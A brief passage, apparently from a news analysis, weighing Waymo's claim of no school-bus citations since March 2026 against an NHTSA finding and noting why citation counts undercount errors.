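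Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's finding if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. But citations, like complaints to the retailer, are an incomplete measure of errors. Austin's citations came from cameras mounted on buses, so a violation that no camera records is unlikely to lead to one. Schools have also been closed for the summer for a good part of the time since March.
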